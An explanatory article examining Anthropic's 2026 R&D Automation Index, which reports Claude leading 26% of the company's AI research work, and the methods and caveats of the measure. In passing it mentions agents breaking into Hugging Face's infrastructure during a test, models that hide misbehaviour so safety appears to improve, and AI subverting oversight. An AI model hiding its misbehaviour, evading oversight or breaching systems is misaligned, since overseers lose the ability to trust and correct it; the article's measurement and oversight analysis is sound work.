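# Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research and development, February to August 2026

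## What Anthropic reported in September 2026, and why it began to measure

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development (AI R&D) work in August, up from under 1% in February. The figures are from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), also gives the comparison with February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when Claude does most of the work from start to finish on a high-level request while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level below that, "collaborates", where Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

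Anthropic calls the measure behind these numbers the R&D Automation Index. According to IT之家, the company describes it as a prototype and says that comparing laboratories would first require a common method and independent verification.

### What the work consists of

In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from earlier in 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divided the work of building frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training of the model. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out which ideas to try next. In one engineering example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours by testing one environment setting at a time. Favaro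 and Clark wrote that this kind of work usually takes two to three days.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws nearly the same line between research scientists and research engineers. It includes allocating compute (the processing power of AI chips) and designing benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) among the scientists' tasks. The engineers monitor experiments, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and collect datasets. The report places raising money, hiring people and renting hardware outside the core of AI R&D.

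Definitions of AI R&D differ on whether to include safety and security research, which affects any percentage calculated from them. Toner and colleagues counted work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also included safety and security research. So does Anthropic, which reports safety research as a share of its AI R&D compute.

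If AI takes over enough of this work, the end point is recursive self-improvement, a term Favaro and Clark use to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Toner and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than humans would set off an "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable AI systems, which then find further improvements, with as many copies working in parallel as the available compute can run. Compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could slow the loop. Chan and colleagues called the empirical evidence for the stronger scenarios limited.

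Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement and that it was not inevitable. They said people at the company still set the goals, while Claude could often find the method by itself. They saw a large gap between Claude and skilled humans in judging which goals to choose. The August figure of zero for fully autonomous work is consistent with their account.

### The report and its occasion

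Favaro also wrote the September report, with Phillie Wright. Both work at the Anthropic Institute, which the company set up to address the social challenges of frontier AI. Clark set the direction of the research, other researchers at Anthropic developed the technical proof of concept, and outside experts helped look for weaknesses in the proposals at a separate workshop. These details come from Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on the forum of the Korean PyTorch community.

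The immediate occasion was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from days earlier in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. According to Park, Amodei gave two reasons: recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, and during a test of cyber capabilities at OpenAI, a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first claim holds only if recursive self-improvement is defined more loosely than Favaro and Clark define it, to mean that AI takes a large part in building the next AI but doesn't build it alone. A company where Claude leads a quarter of the work meets the looser definition but falls well short of the strict one.

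Amodei was not alone, since by Park's count 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Before September, Anthropic had also argued for having the option to slow down. In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. They added that a joint pause requires each developer to verify that the others have stopped, and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

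Measurement matters here because nobody can negotiate a slowdown if only the companies know how fast development is moving. Anthropic said it wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). According to Wheatley, the company reasons that labs are using AI to develop still more powerful models, and that people could fail to understand how dangerous those models are. The shift to watch for is from "collaborates" to "leads", when AI starts to make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

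The 26% is Anthropic's own figure about itself, produced in support of a policy its chief executive had just argued for. To address the obvious worry about bias, Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, though it had not yet done so in September. They would have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor these metrics. Anthropic also said it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing.

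### What outsiders could see before

Most published evidence about AI concerns finished models. SWE-bench gives a model a real code base and bug report and checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete at a given reliability. Neither score shows how much of the next model the current one is building. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that measuring AI's effect on AI development requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues added that the benchmarks lean heavily towards software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as generating and ranking ideas. They also thought it unclear how much a better score increases output once a model has to fit into a real workplace.

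Park argues for measuring production in terms of inputs and outputs. An outsider who knows how much compute a company uses, what it uses it for, and which models it produces can begin to estimate when the next model will arrive and how strong it will be.

The internal evidence that companies did release also had problems. Anthropic had published the share of merged code that Claude wrote (more than 80%) and had asked staff how much more they produced with AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration in AI R&D before full automation. The second objection seems more important for the later index. Asking only whether AI R&D was fully automated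 would have produced a "no" in both February and August and missed any progress in between, which a graded index can register. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about the productivity gains that Anthropic attributed to its Mythos model, described better measurement as "hard but doable".

CSET's January 2026 report had already complained that what outsiders knew about the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The early transparency laws did not ask for indicators of automation. The report came out of a day-and-a-half closed workshop in July 2025, with participants from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner and colleagues found that the companies were using their own best models to build better ones, often before the public had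 access to those models. One participant from a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

The workshop's participants worried mainly that automation would leave people with less understanding and control of the research, and less time to respond to new capabilities. In the scenario that troubled them most, AI R&D speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world. Participants disagreed widely about how likely this was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that it justified preparing now.

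CSET found that participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to a high degree of automation and the other a slower climb and an early plateau. The camps held different assumptions about how AI R&D works, so new data on automation, including Anthropic's, might not settle the dispute. For example, someone who thinks the choice of research direction is what limits progress can accept the 26% figure and still expect a plateau. Favaro and Clark hold that most progress is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, try again), and on that view the same figure is a good reason to expect acceleration. Toner and colleagues still wanted more systematic data because it could at least give a much clearer picture of how far automation had gone.

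### Extent and effects

In March 2026 Chan, of the research organisation GovAI, and his co-authors turned this demand into a list of metrics. They separated the extent of automation from its effects on AI progress and human oversight.

For extent, Chan and colleagues proposed three kinds of evidence:

- evaluations of AI on R&D tasks and randomised trials that compare humans with AI, as early signs of what AI could take over;
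- records of actual practice, such as staff surveys, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and the way researchers divide their time;
- organisational data, including researcher headcount, the distribution of compute, the permissions that AI systems hold, and the share of R&D spending that goes to capital.

Automation can affect both the overall rate of progress and the balance between safety and capabilities. Chan and colleagues suspected that safety research might be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can make safety appear to improve when it has not. They also defined an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the R&D process needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap by freeing researchers to review more, and AI systems leave logs that a human colleague would not. But it can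 also widen the gap, because AI systems produce more code and experiments for people to check, and researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot an error. Their proposed metrics include retrospective studies of how well oversight worked and counts of incidents in which an AI system subverted it.

They thought no single metric would be enough. A rise in the use of AI for high-stakes decisions might be harmless on its own, but it could be a serious concern if defects in AI-generated work were also rising. They also expected companies to share some of the numbers only with auditors or governments, to protect commercial secrets or staff privacy.

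Under this scheme, the R&D Automation Index measures the extent of automation. The rise from under 1% to 26% does not by itself show how fast AI progressed or whether human review kept up.

Anthropic's other two measurements relate more directly to effects. It reported that in August 2026 monitors covered all agent activity on its systems and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, and that people reviewed about 50 cases a week. It measured compute for the week of 13 to 20 July, when safety research used about 6% of all AI R&D compute and about 12% of the compute used in AI-driven AI R&D. If the second pool is part of the first, safety compute was roughly twice as likely as the rest to go into AI-driven work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers both shares conservative because they leave out work that serves both capabilities and safety, as well as the compute that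 runs its safety classifiers. Safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so neither share measures total effort.

The search for measures has continued since. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's trend in pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. On 4 December Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss is also a property of the model, and it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss alone would therefore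 miss a jump in Claude's share of AI R&D that came from better reinforcement learning.

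## The six-level scale and what "leads" means

Anthropic took the scale for Claude's share of the work from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a post of 17 June 2026 in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In it, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho tried to list the tasks that make up AI R&D at a frontier company, and rated from 0 to 5 how far they thought current AI systems automated each one. The newsletter's pieces are fairly informal, and Epoch AI notes that they give their authors' views and not necessarily its own.

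### A task list for AI research

The list was meant to improve forecasts. People who predict when AI will automate AI research mostly extend trends in other quantities. Some project how much compute the laboratories will have in five years, but they have to guess how much it takes to match a top researcher. Others extend the trend in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, as the scenario *AI 2027* did to predict when "superhuman coders" would arrive. Epoch AI objects that the tasks behind that measure leave out much of what makes research hard. A model that can fine-tune a small GPT-2 may still be unable to coordinate five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success.

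Economists who study automation usually start from a list of tasks. In the United States the standard one is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations and their tasks and skills. *AI Impact Review*, a survey of research methods published on the O\*NET website, found that much of the research it covered relied on O\*NET. Researchers have used the database to estimate how many American workers hold jobs that language models might heavily affect, and how much AI might add to economic growth.

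The database is too coarse for a frontier laboratory. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", and almost everything an AI engineer does fits that description. A single rating for that task would have to cover both fixing a broken script and designing a new way to train models, and it would probably be wrong about at least one of them.

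Epoch AI's list has six categories that follow the research cycle, each with its own inputs and outputs. The "Run" category, for instance, might start with a benchmark and the software around it and end with final results. It covers monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping deployed models reliable. Each of these activities breaks down into tasks, and the whole list has over sixty.

The authors split a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. They made especially fine splits in tasks that call for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. They considered sorting tasks by stage of model development instead, but "writing code for experiments" would then have appeared several times, and other tasks would not have fitted any stage.

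### The six levels

The table gives Epoch AI's definitions, divided into what AI does and what is left to people. The AL numbers are Anthropic's notation.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Adds nothing | The whole task |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | The same work in the same way as before |
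| AL2 | Assists | Brings "meaningful speed ups or improvements to parts of the task" | Mostly drive the work, and review everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does "large chunks under close human direction" | Make the decisions and stitch the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task "end to end from a high-level ask" | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

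Anthropic kept this structure. IT之家 lists five of the company's six labels: no AI involvement, AI assistance, AI collaboration, AI leading and full autonomy. The missing label is presumably Epoch AI's "marginal". IT之家 also describes the top two levels a little more starkly than Epoch AI does. At AL4 people only supervise, whereas Epoch AI also has them correct course and approve the output. At AL5 AI needs no human intervention, whereas Epoch AI allows for a little. The journalist may just have shortened the definitions, but the wording of AL5 matters because Anthropic reported no work at that level, and a count of zero is easier to get under the stricter definition.

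The two organisations also rated different things. Epoch AI's authors gave their own opinion of what AI systems in general could do for each task. Anthropic applied the scale to its own list of tasks and rated what Claude actually did within the company.

IT之家 compares the levels to those for self-driving cars. The comparison conveys the general idea but is misleading at level 4, because a Level 4 car drives itself within a limited area and needs nobody to watch the road, while AL4 work still has a supervisor.

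Each level combines how much of the task AI does with how closely people direct it. The two usually change together, but not always. An engineer might dictate every step of a job while Claude writes all the code, which looks like AL4 by volume but is AL3 by closeness of direction. Or Claude might do one small part of a job unsupervised while a person does the rest by hand, which fits AL2 by volume and no level very well by direction. Anyone who applies the scale needs a rule for such cases, and two careful people could choose different rules.

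### A failed data pipeline

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collects, cleans and delivers data, such as the text for a training run. Suppose a pipeline stops working overnight.

At AL4, an engineer asks Claude to find out why the pipeline stopped and get it running again. Claude reads the logs, forms and tests a theory, and discovers that one supplier has changed its file format. It then writes a fix, runs the tests, processes the missing data and reports back. The engineer has decided at least that the pipeline was worth repairing that morning and that the repair is good enough to use. The engineer may also make a decision partway through, which is the course correction in Epoch AI's definition. For example, if Claude proposes to throw away the files it can't read, the engineer might tell it to convert them instead, because they hold most of the data in some rare language.

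The same repair at AL3 takes much more of the engineer's attention. She asks Claude to find the first error in the logs, reads the answer and decides which of two possible causes to pursue. Then she asks for a new version of one function, puts it in place herself and restarts the pipeline. Claude may have written every line of the new code, but she put the diagnosis together.

At AL5, software detects the failure and starts Claude, which repairs the pipeline and deploys the new version. The engineer might read a note about it later, or might never hear about it.

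The line between AL4 and AL5 therefore depends partly on company rules. If a company requires a person to approve every change to its code, none of its coding work can reach AL5 under the strict wording, however good the model is. An engineer who glances at and approves fifty repairs a day is formally supervising AL4 work, though her involvement might count as "little" under Epoch AI's definition of AL5. The August figure of zero could mean that Claude still needed real supervision on every task, or that people were still approving work they rarely changed.

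### What counts as leading

Anthropic describes the measurement as how much of AI R&D is "performed by AI itself". "Performed" is accurate because an AL4 rating describes who carried out the work.

The rating would be the same whether the pipeline fed Anthropic's next frontier model or an experiment that nobody needed any more. It also doesn't depend on how much time Claude saves. Claude saved days of work in the debugging case that Favaro and Clark described, but a task could also reach AL4 if Claude spent six hours on it and the engineer then needed an hour to check a repair she could have made herself in forty minutes. Epoch AI lists the fraction of tasks that AI automates and the uplift that researchers get on each task as separate trends to follow.

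It is less clear whether "leads" covers the choice of goals. Epoch AI's definition doesn't require AI to set the direction of research, whereas Wheatley's account of the level suggests that AI does so. A task at AL4 begins with a request from a person, so the person has chosen its goal. The two accounts agree only where the task is itself a choice of direction. Epoch AI gives one such task, "deciding what experiment to run next", as an example of how to classify AI use inside a laboratory. If Claude led that task, it would compare the options and pick one for a researcher to approve. Claude would then have real influence over the direction of research, although someone could still overrule it.

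So 26% at AL4 could describe a company where Claude does a quarter of the routine engineering and has no part in setting the agenda, or one where Claude picks many of the experiments. Only a breakdown by type of task would distinguish the two.

AL5 has a similar limit. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of forecasts of an intelligence explosion, wrote in September 2026 that it was "a bit unclear" what the level would look like. To him it seemed to mean full autonomy on a single task, which is much less than an AI system building its own successor. He expects AI to be able to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between those tasks, which he thinks is hard to formalise but still essential.

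If Narayanan is right, every task on a list could reach AL5 while the laboratory still depended on its staff, because the work that connects the tasks is not on the list. His prediction can be challenged because a good list would include some of that work, and Epoch AI's list already includes judgement calls and writing memos. But his objection applies to any index made of separate tasks, and it gets stronger as the share approaches 100%.

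### Shares and averages

The levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Nobody has shown that the step from AL3 to AL4 is as large as the step from AL1 to AL2, or defined how to compare the two. The share of work above a given level is therefore a better summary than the average level.

Two ways of scoring the levels can rank the same teams differently, even if both keep the levels in the same order. For example, research Team A might do all its work at AL3, while Team B does half at AL2 and half at AL5. If the level numbers serve as scores, Team A averages 3 and Team B averages 3.5, so Team B looks more automated. If each level is instead scored by the percentage of human effort it removes, with invented values of 0, 5, 20, 70, 90 and 100 for AL0 to AL5, Team A averages 70 and Team B averages 60, so Team A looks more automated.

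A share above a threshold doesn't have this problem. For a threshold *k* it is

S(*k*) = (total weight of tasks at level *k* or higher) ÷ (total weight of all tasks),

where the weight is however much each task counts. No scores for the levels appear in the formula, so no choice of scores can change the result. Half of Team B's work is at AL4 or above and none of Team A's is, under either scoring.

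The choice of threshold still matters, so it helps that Anthropic published figures for more than one. At AL3 or above, the ranking reverses, with 100% for Team A and 50% for Team B. Over 90% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or higher, 26% was at AL4 and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at exactly AL3 and less than 10% was below it. In August, Claude did most of Anthropic's AI R&D in large pieces while people directed it closely.

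A lot of the work also falls just below the threshold for the headline figure. If a tenth of the AL3 work were borderline and a slightly more generous grader moved it up to AL4, the share that Claude led would rise from 26% to about 32%. The threshold can also hide or exaggerate change over time, since a task that moves from AL1 to AL3 adds nothing to the AL4 share, while a small improvement that moves a task from AL3 to AL4 counts in full.

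*General capability*, a forum essay on the difficulty of graphing AI capability, makes a more general version of the argument. It describes two steps, one from a measurement to the thing measured and another from that thing to what people care about. If one person beats another on a maths test, she is probably better at maths, even if the test is mediocre, but both steps would have to be almost exact to say how much better she is. For Anthropic's index, the first step runs from a grade to the real degree of automation, and the second from automation to the pace of AI progress. A higher share in August than in February is reasonable evidence that Claude was doing more of the work with less direction. Showing that the company was 26 times closer to any goal would require much more evidence.

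### Epoch AI's own reservations

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and suggests that others find better methods, such as internal benchmarks. It hopes an improved version could produce a trend worth extrapolating, but expects this to be tricky because nobody knows which tasks AI would have to automate to set off an intelligence explosion. It adds that, on some definitions, an explosion could start well before full automation, since AI would already be giving researchers substantial help. If so, a long run of zeros at AL5 would not be very reassuring.

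They also worry that the list describes the way people do research. For example, people write memos to summarise what they have learned, but AI systems that share information in other ways might not need to. A task like that could stay at a low level for years without slowing anything down, and an index that included it would understate how far automation had gone. In the extreme case, AI would make progress in ways that look nothing like current research, and a list of human tasks would "completely miss the action". This is less of a problem for Anthropic's list for now, because the list comes from work the company did in July 2026, when Claude was already doing much of it. But the list is fixed, so the faster AI changes the way Anthropic works, the sooner it will be out of date.

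## How the list of tasks was built and which work it covers

Anthropic built its list of tasks from the work its own staff did in July 2026. For each week, it randomly sampled 20% of the people in the departments that do AI R&D. A Claude research agent then read Slack messages and other internal documents to reconstruct what each person had worked on. This produced about 15,000 tasks, according to IT之家, which Anthropic grouped into 542 nodes. It then kept the list fixed so that it could rate the same work in other months.

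### The weekly draw

Anthropic drew a new sample each week, so if the draws were independent, an employee had a 59% chance of appearing at least once in four weeks (1 − 0.8⁴). That is enough to capture work that many people do all the time, but a job that one person did once in July had only a one-in-five chance of getting onto the list. Some of the most important work at a laboratory is rare. For example, a company starts its largest training runs only occasionally, and the decisions about when and how to start one might all fall in the same week.

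A rough calculation gives an idea of how big a task is. Suppose the relevant departments employ 1,500 people (an invented figure). Four weekly draws of 300 people would cover 1,200 working weeks, so 15,000 tasks would average 12 or 13 per person per week, or two to three a day. Tasks of that size might include tracking down a failed job or plotting an experiment's results. A three-month research project would appear on the list only in pieces.

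On the same assumptions, sampling error has little effect on the headline figure of 26%. If each task counted equally and tasks varied independently, the 95% margin of error would be less than one percentage point. In the worst case, where everything a person did in a given week was at the same level, it would be about 2.5 points. Decisions about which work to include and how to weight it can change the figure much more.

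### Why sample records

METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's earlier staff survey for its sample size and for the granularity and framing of its questions. Sampling work records avoids much of this. Employees with strong feelings about AI can't opt into a random sample, and nobody has to guess how long a job would have taken without Claude. However, work records miss anything that nobody wrote down, which a survey could cover.

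Anthropic's stated aims also favour using records over employees' opinions of their own productivity, which are much harder to check. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, Park explains that the company wanted a method that outsiders could verify and other developers could adopt. An outside evaluator with access to the same Slack messages could draw a second sample, repeat the reconstruction and see whether it produced a similar list.

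Park reports that Anthropic pairs the measurements with its Advanced AI Framework, a 19-page policy proposal from June 2026. The proposal would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks, involve outside evaluators, and keep publishing their results, risks and incidents. The measurements are also meant to give outsiders a starting point for monitoring the pace of development. IT之家 adds that Anthropic expects such indicators to help show whether automation keeps rising and how far away recursive self-improvement is. To be useful for that, the list of tasks has to include the work that people still do as well as the work Claude does well, because the remaining human work determines the distance.

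### From 15,000 tasks to 542 nodes

Of the 542 nodes, 378 are at the finest level of detail, and each of these covers about 40 tasks on average. The other 164 are presumably broader headings that contain the finer ones. Epoch AI's list has just over sixty tasks, about a sixth of the number of nodes at the finest level here.

If a percentage calculated from the list included both a heading and the nodes under it, it would count the same work twice and give extra weight to work with many layers of headings. Using only the 378 finest-grained nodes avoids this. If each of those counted equally, 26% would be about 98 nodes.

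The size of the nodes also affects the result. Suppose one node contains both repairing data pipelines, which Claude leads, and deciding which data to collect, where it only assists. The node might be rated "collaborates", and none of its work would count towards the 26%. If Anthropic split the node in two, the pipeline repairs would count, even though the work was the same. Finer nodes reduce this kind of error but leave fewer examples in each node. A node with four tasks in the sample gives a much less reliable estimate of how common the work is than a node with four hundred.

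### Which work counts

IT之家 describes the items as model R&D tasks, which excludes sales and legal work. They presumably cover the engineering and research that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes, plus safety research.

The boundary is less obvious for engineers who build products around a finished model. They write a lot of code, which is Claude's strongest area. If such a team did a tenth of the combined work and Claude led half of the team's part, including the team would raise a figure of 26% to 28.4%. Including a team of the same size where Claude led none of the work would lower it to 23.4%. A difference between two laboratories' figures could therefore reflect which teams each one counted as part of research.

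The table illustrates each of the main kinds of work with an example that doesn't come from Anthropic's list. The last two columns show why a list that starts from written records is likely to cover some kinds of work better than others.

| Kind of work | Example | What people usually write down | What they often don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Finding out why an upgrade crashes training jobs | The error report and the code change | Theories the engineer rejected while reading the logs |
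| Experiments | Testing whether a new setting makes training faster | The settings, the results and a short summary | A hunch that the first result came from a bug |
| Data | Repairing a pipeline after a supplier changes its file format | The alert and the fix | An hour of reading samples to see if the text is any good |
| Infrastructure | Moving jobs away from faulty chips | Tickets and automatic logs | A phone call with the supplier |
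| Research direction | Dropping one training method and moving its team to another | A memo that announces the decision | Months of conversation before the memo |

### Work that nobody writes down

The list probably misses more of the work of choosing research directions than of any other kind. A researcher might think about a problem on the way home, talk it over at lunch and decide not to run an experiment that would have used a week of compute. If she doesn't mention any of this on Slack, the agent can't find it. The agent can read the resulting memo, but the memo may look like one small writing task, and Claude may well have drafted it.

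This probably makes the index too high, because people do nearly all the unrecorded thinking and talking, while an AI agent leaves a log of its commands. For example, if unrecorded work made up a fifth of all AI R&D and Claude played almost no part in it, Claude's share would fall from 26% of the recorded work to about 21% of the total, and the share at "collaborates" or above would fall from 90% to 72%.

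The list can also miss work that Claude did. An engineer may ask Claude to write a fix in a private session and then post only "fixed" in the team's channel, which makes the repair look like her own work unless someone later finds the session's records. Claude may also do small chores that nobody mentions. These gaps seem easier to close than those left by unrecorded conversations, such as ones at lunch, because an agent with access to the session logs can read them.

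The number of tasks listed for a week also depends on how people record their work. Someone who posts an update after each of six small repairs could end up with six tasks, while someone who spends the same week on one hard question and posts a single update on Friday might end up with one. Whether this distorts the percentage depends on how much each task counts.

### How much each node counts

The 26% is a weighted share, so it depends on the weights as well as the ratings. IT之家 gives the number of tasks and nodes but not the weights. At least three weightings would be reasonable: counting every node equally, counting every task equally, or weighting each node by the staff time it takes. The invented example below applies all three to the same work and ratings.

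| Level of the work | Nodes | Tasks | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads | 26 | 400 | 400 |
| Claude collaborates | 66 | 560 | 2,800 |
| Below "collaborates" | 8 | 40 | 400 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| **Share that Claude leads** | **26%** | **40%** | **11%** |

In this example, Claude leads many tasks of about an hour each, so its share is large by number of tasks but small by staff hours. If those tasks took ten hours each, its share of the hours would be 56%. A reader can't tell from the 26% share alone which case is closer to the truth.

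Anthropic met a similar problem in its Economic Index, a separate project that tracks how people use Claude in different jobs and places. Its counts of uses showed how widely people used Claude but not how substantial the work was, so they didn't distinguish a report that takes five minutes from one that takes much longer.

If tasks are weighted by current staff time, a task shrinks in the index as Claude gets better at it, because automation reduces the staff time needed. Suppose two tasks would each take ten hours by hand. Claude leads the first, which now takes a person one hour of supervision, and collaborates on the second, which still takes five. Claude then leads 17% of the work when measured by current staff time (one hour out of six), but half when measured by the time the tasks would have taken without AI. Using the time without AI avoids the problem, but someone has to estimate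 it, and the estimate gets harder to check as people stop doing the task themselves.

None of these weights measures importance. Choosing between two training methods might take a few people one afternoon and determine how the company uses its compute for months. That choice would count for less than a week of routine repairs if tasks were weighted by hours.

### A July list for February's work

A consumer price index has much the same design as Anthropic's measure. Statisticians choose a basket of goods and find out what it costs in different months. Since the basket stays the same, the index moves only when prices do. For Anthropic's measure, if the weights are fixed along with the list, the share that Claude leads in month *t* is

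S(*t*) = *w*₁*L*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*L*₂(*t*) + … ,

where *w* is a node's fixed weight, *L*(*t*) is 1 if Claude leads that node's work in month *t* and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights add up to 1. Only the *L* terms can change. Without a fixed list, Anthropic could raise its score simply by moving people onto work that Claude already led.

Because the list is based on a July sample, it should fit August well and February less well. By July, people may have been spending time on tasks that hardly existed in the winter, such as checking the output of dozens of agents at once. Anthropic would then have to rate those tasks for February from very few examples or leave them out of the comparison.

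A July list can also exaggerate growth since February. People tend to do more of a task when it takes less effort, and Claude greatly reduces the effort some tasks take. Suppose the tasks Claude learned to lead during the spring made up 15% of the work in February and 26% by July. Claude's share would then rise from almost nothing to 26% on the July list, but only to 15% on a February list. Price statistics have the same problem when they use a basket from the end of a period, which gives more weight to whatever people bought more of because it got cheaper.

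Weighting by staff time could reverse this bias, since people may spend fewer hours on a task even as the number of tasks rises. Staff also move to whatever is holding up the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, so a list from July would probably contain more review work than one from the previous year.

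### How the list ages

After July, the list could start to understate how much of the current work Claude leads. For example, Claude might lead 26 of 100 equally weighted tasks. If people then ask for four times as many of those 26 because they cost so little, Claude leads 104 of 178 tasks, or 58%, but the frozen list still gives 26%. Which number is better depends on what the extra tasks are worth. The 26% figure may be more sensible if they are many small tests that nobody would have paid for before, but it misses a real change in how the company does research if they include experiments that used to be too expensive to try.

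Before the index came out, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog made a broader objection: the fraction of work done by AI is a fairly useless measure because it ignores that "having AIs changes *what work* a company does". Drawing up the list in July answers part of this objection, but the list was then frozen, so the objection applies again to every later month. The commenter's wording still seems too strong for a short-run figure, because the mix of work probably changes slowly enough over a month or two for the fraction to be informative.

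The list may omit tasks that Claude has taken over completely, because the sample starts from what people did. For example, if software had been detecting failures since the spring and starting Claude to repair them without involving an employee, those repairs might not appear in anyone's week in July, even though they would be the clearest examples of autonomous work. So the finding that Claude did none of the measured work autonomously partly reflects how Anthropic chose what to measure.

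It is hard to say how much work is missing for this reason. Park reports that about 30,000 agents were active at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone. Most may have been working on an employee's request, which could have left a trace on Slack. But with that many agents, even a small fraction working without a request would amount to a lot of activity outside the sample.

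Freezing the list has the advantage that tasks Claude takes over after July stay on it. Suppose that every month Claude fully takes over five tasks out of 100 and people find five new ones to do. If Anthropic redrew the list each month from how people spent their weeks, it would never show any autonomous work, since each task would drop off as soon as people stopped doing it. The frozen list would show 5% autonomous work after one month and 10% after two. However, it would miss the new tasks, which might make up most of what people at the company did after a year or so.

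Statistical offices handle the same trade-off by replacing the basket from time to time and measuring the old and new baskets together for one period. Anthropic could do this with its task list. If the old list gave 40% and the new list gave 34% for the same month, the six-point gap would come from the change of list, and Anthropic could publish it separately from any later growth.

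## How the tasks were graded and how far the grades can be trusted

For each node on the task list, a Claude research agent collected evidence of how people and Claude had done the work in a given month. A separate Claude instance, the judge model, then read the evidence and assigned a level from AL0 to AL5. The judge, which IT之家 calls independent, is independent only of the agent that collected the evidence.

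For a node on repairing data pipelines, the agent might find twelve repairs from August in Slack threads and other records. In nine of them, an engineer asked Claude for a fix and approved the result. In the other three, she worked out the cause herself and had Claude write parts of the code. The judge has to assign one level to this mixture, and would probably choose "leads". Because the agent doesn't assign the grade, it isn't searching for evidence to support one it has already chosen. But the judge can't correct for a repair that the agent missed, so a lopsided search results in a wrong grade.

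Anthropic also asked employees to rate their own areas of work on the same scale, without showing them the agent's evidence. This was sensible, because an AI's opinion can easily sway people. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers had randomly set Claude Code to favour one option or another, and the analysts went with its choice 86% of the time. Employees who had read Claude's file on their own team might have deferred to it in the same way, and their agreement with the judge would then have been little evidence that the grades were right.

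The drawback is that employees rate from memory. An engineer knows about the private sessions and hallway decisions that left no record, but she may know little about how her colleagues worked, and one dramatic failure can distort her view of a whole month. Like METR, Anthropic had doubts about staff estimates. In a March 2026 poll, 130 people on its research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. A level is easier to judge than a multiplier, since nobody has to imagine working without AI. Even so, a grade isn't necessarily wrong because the staff rating differs from it.

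### Grading February in retrospect

The task list dates from July, so any February grades on it must come from old records that the agent read about five months or more after the work was done.

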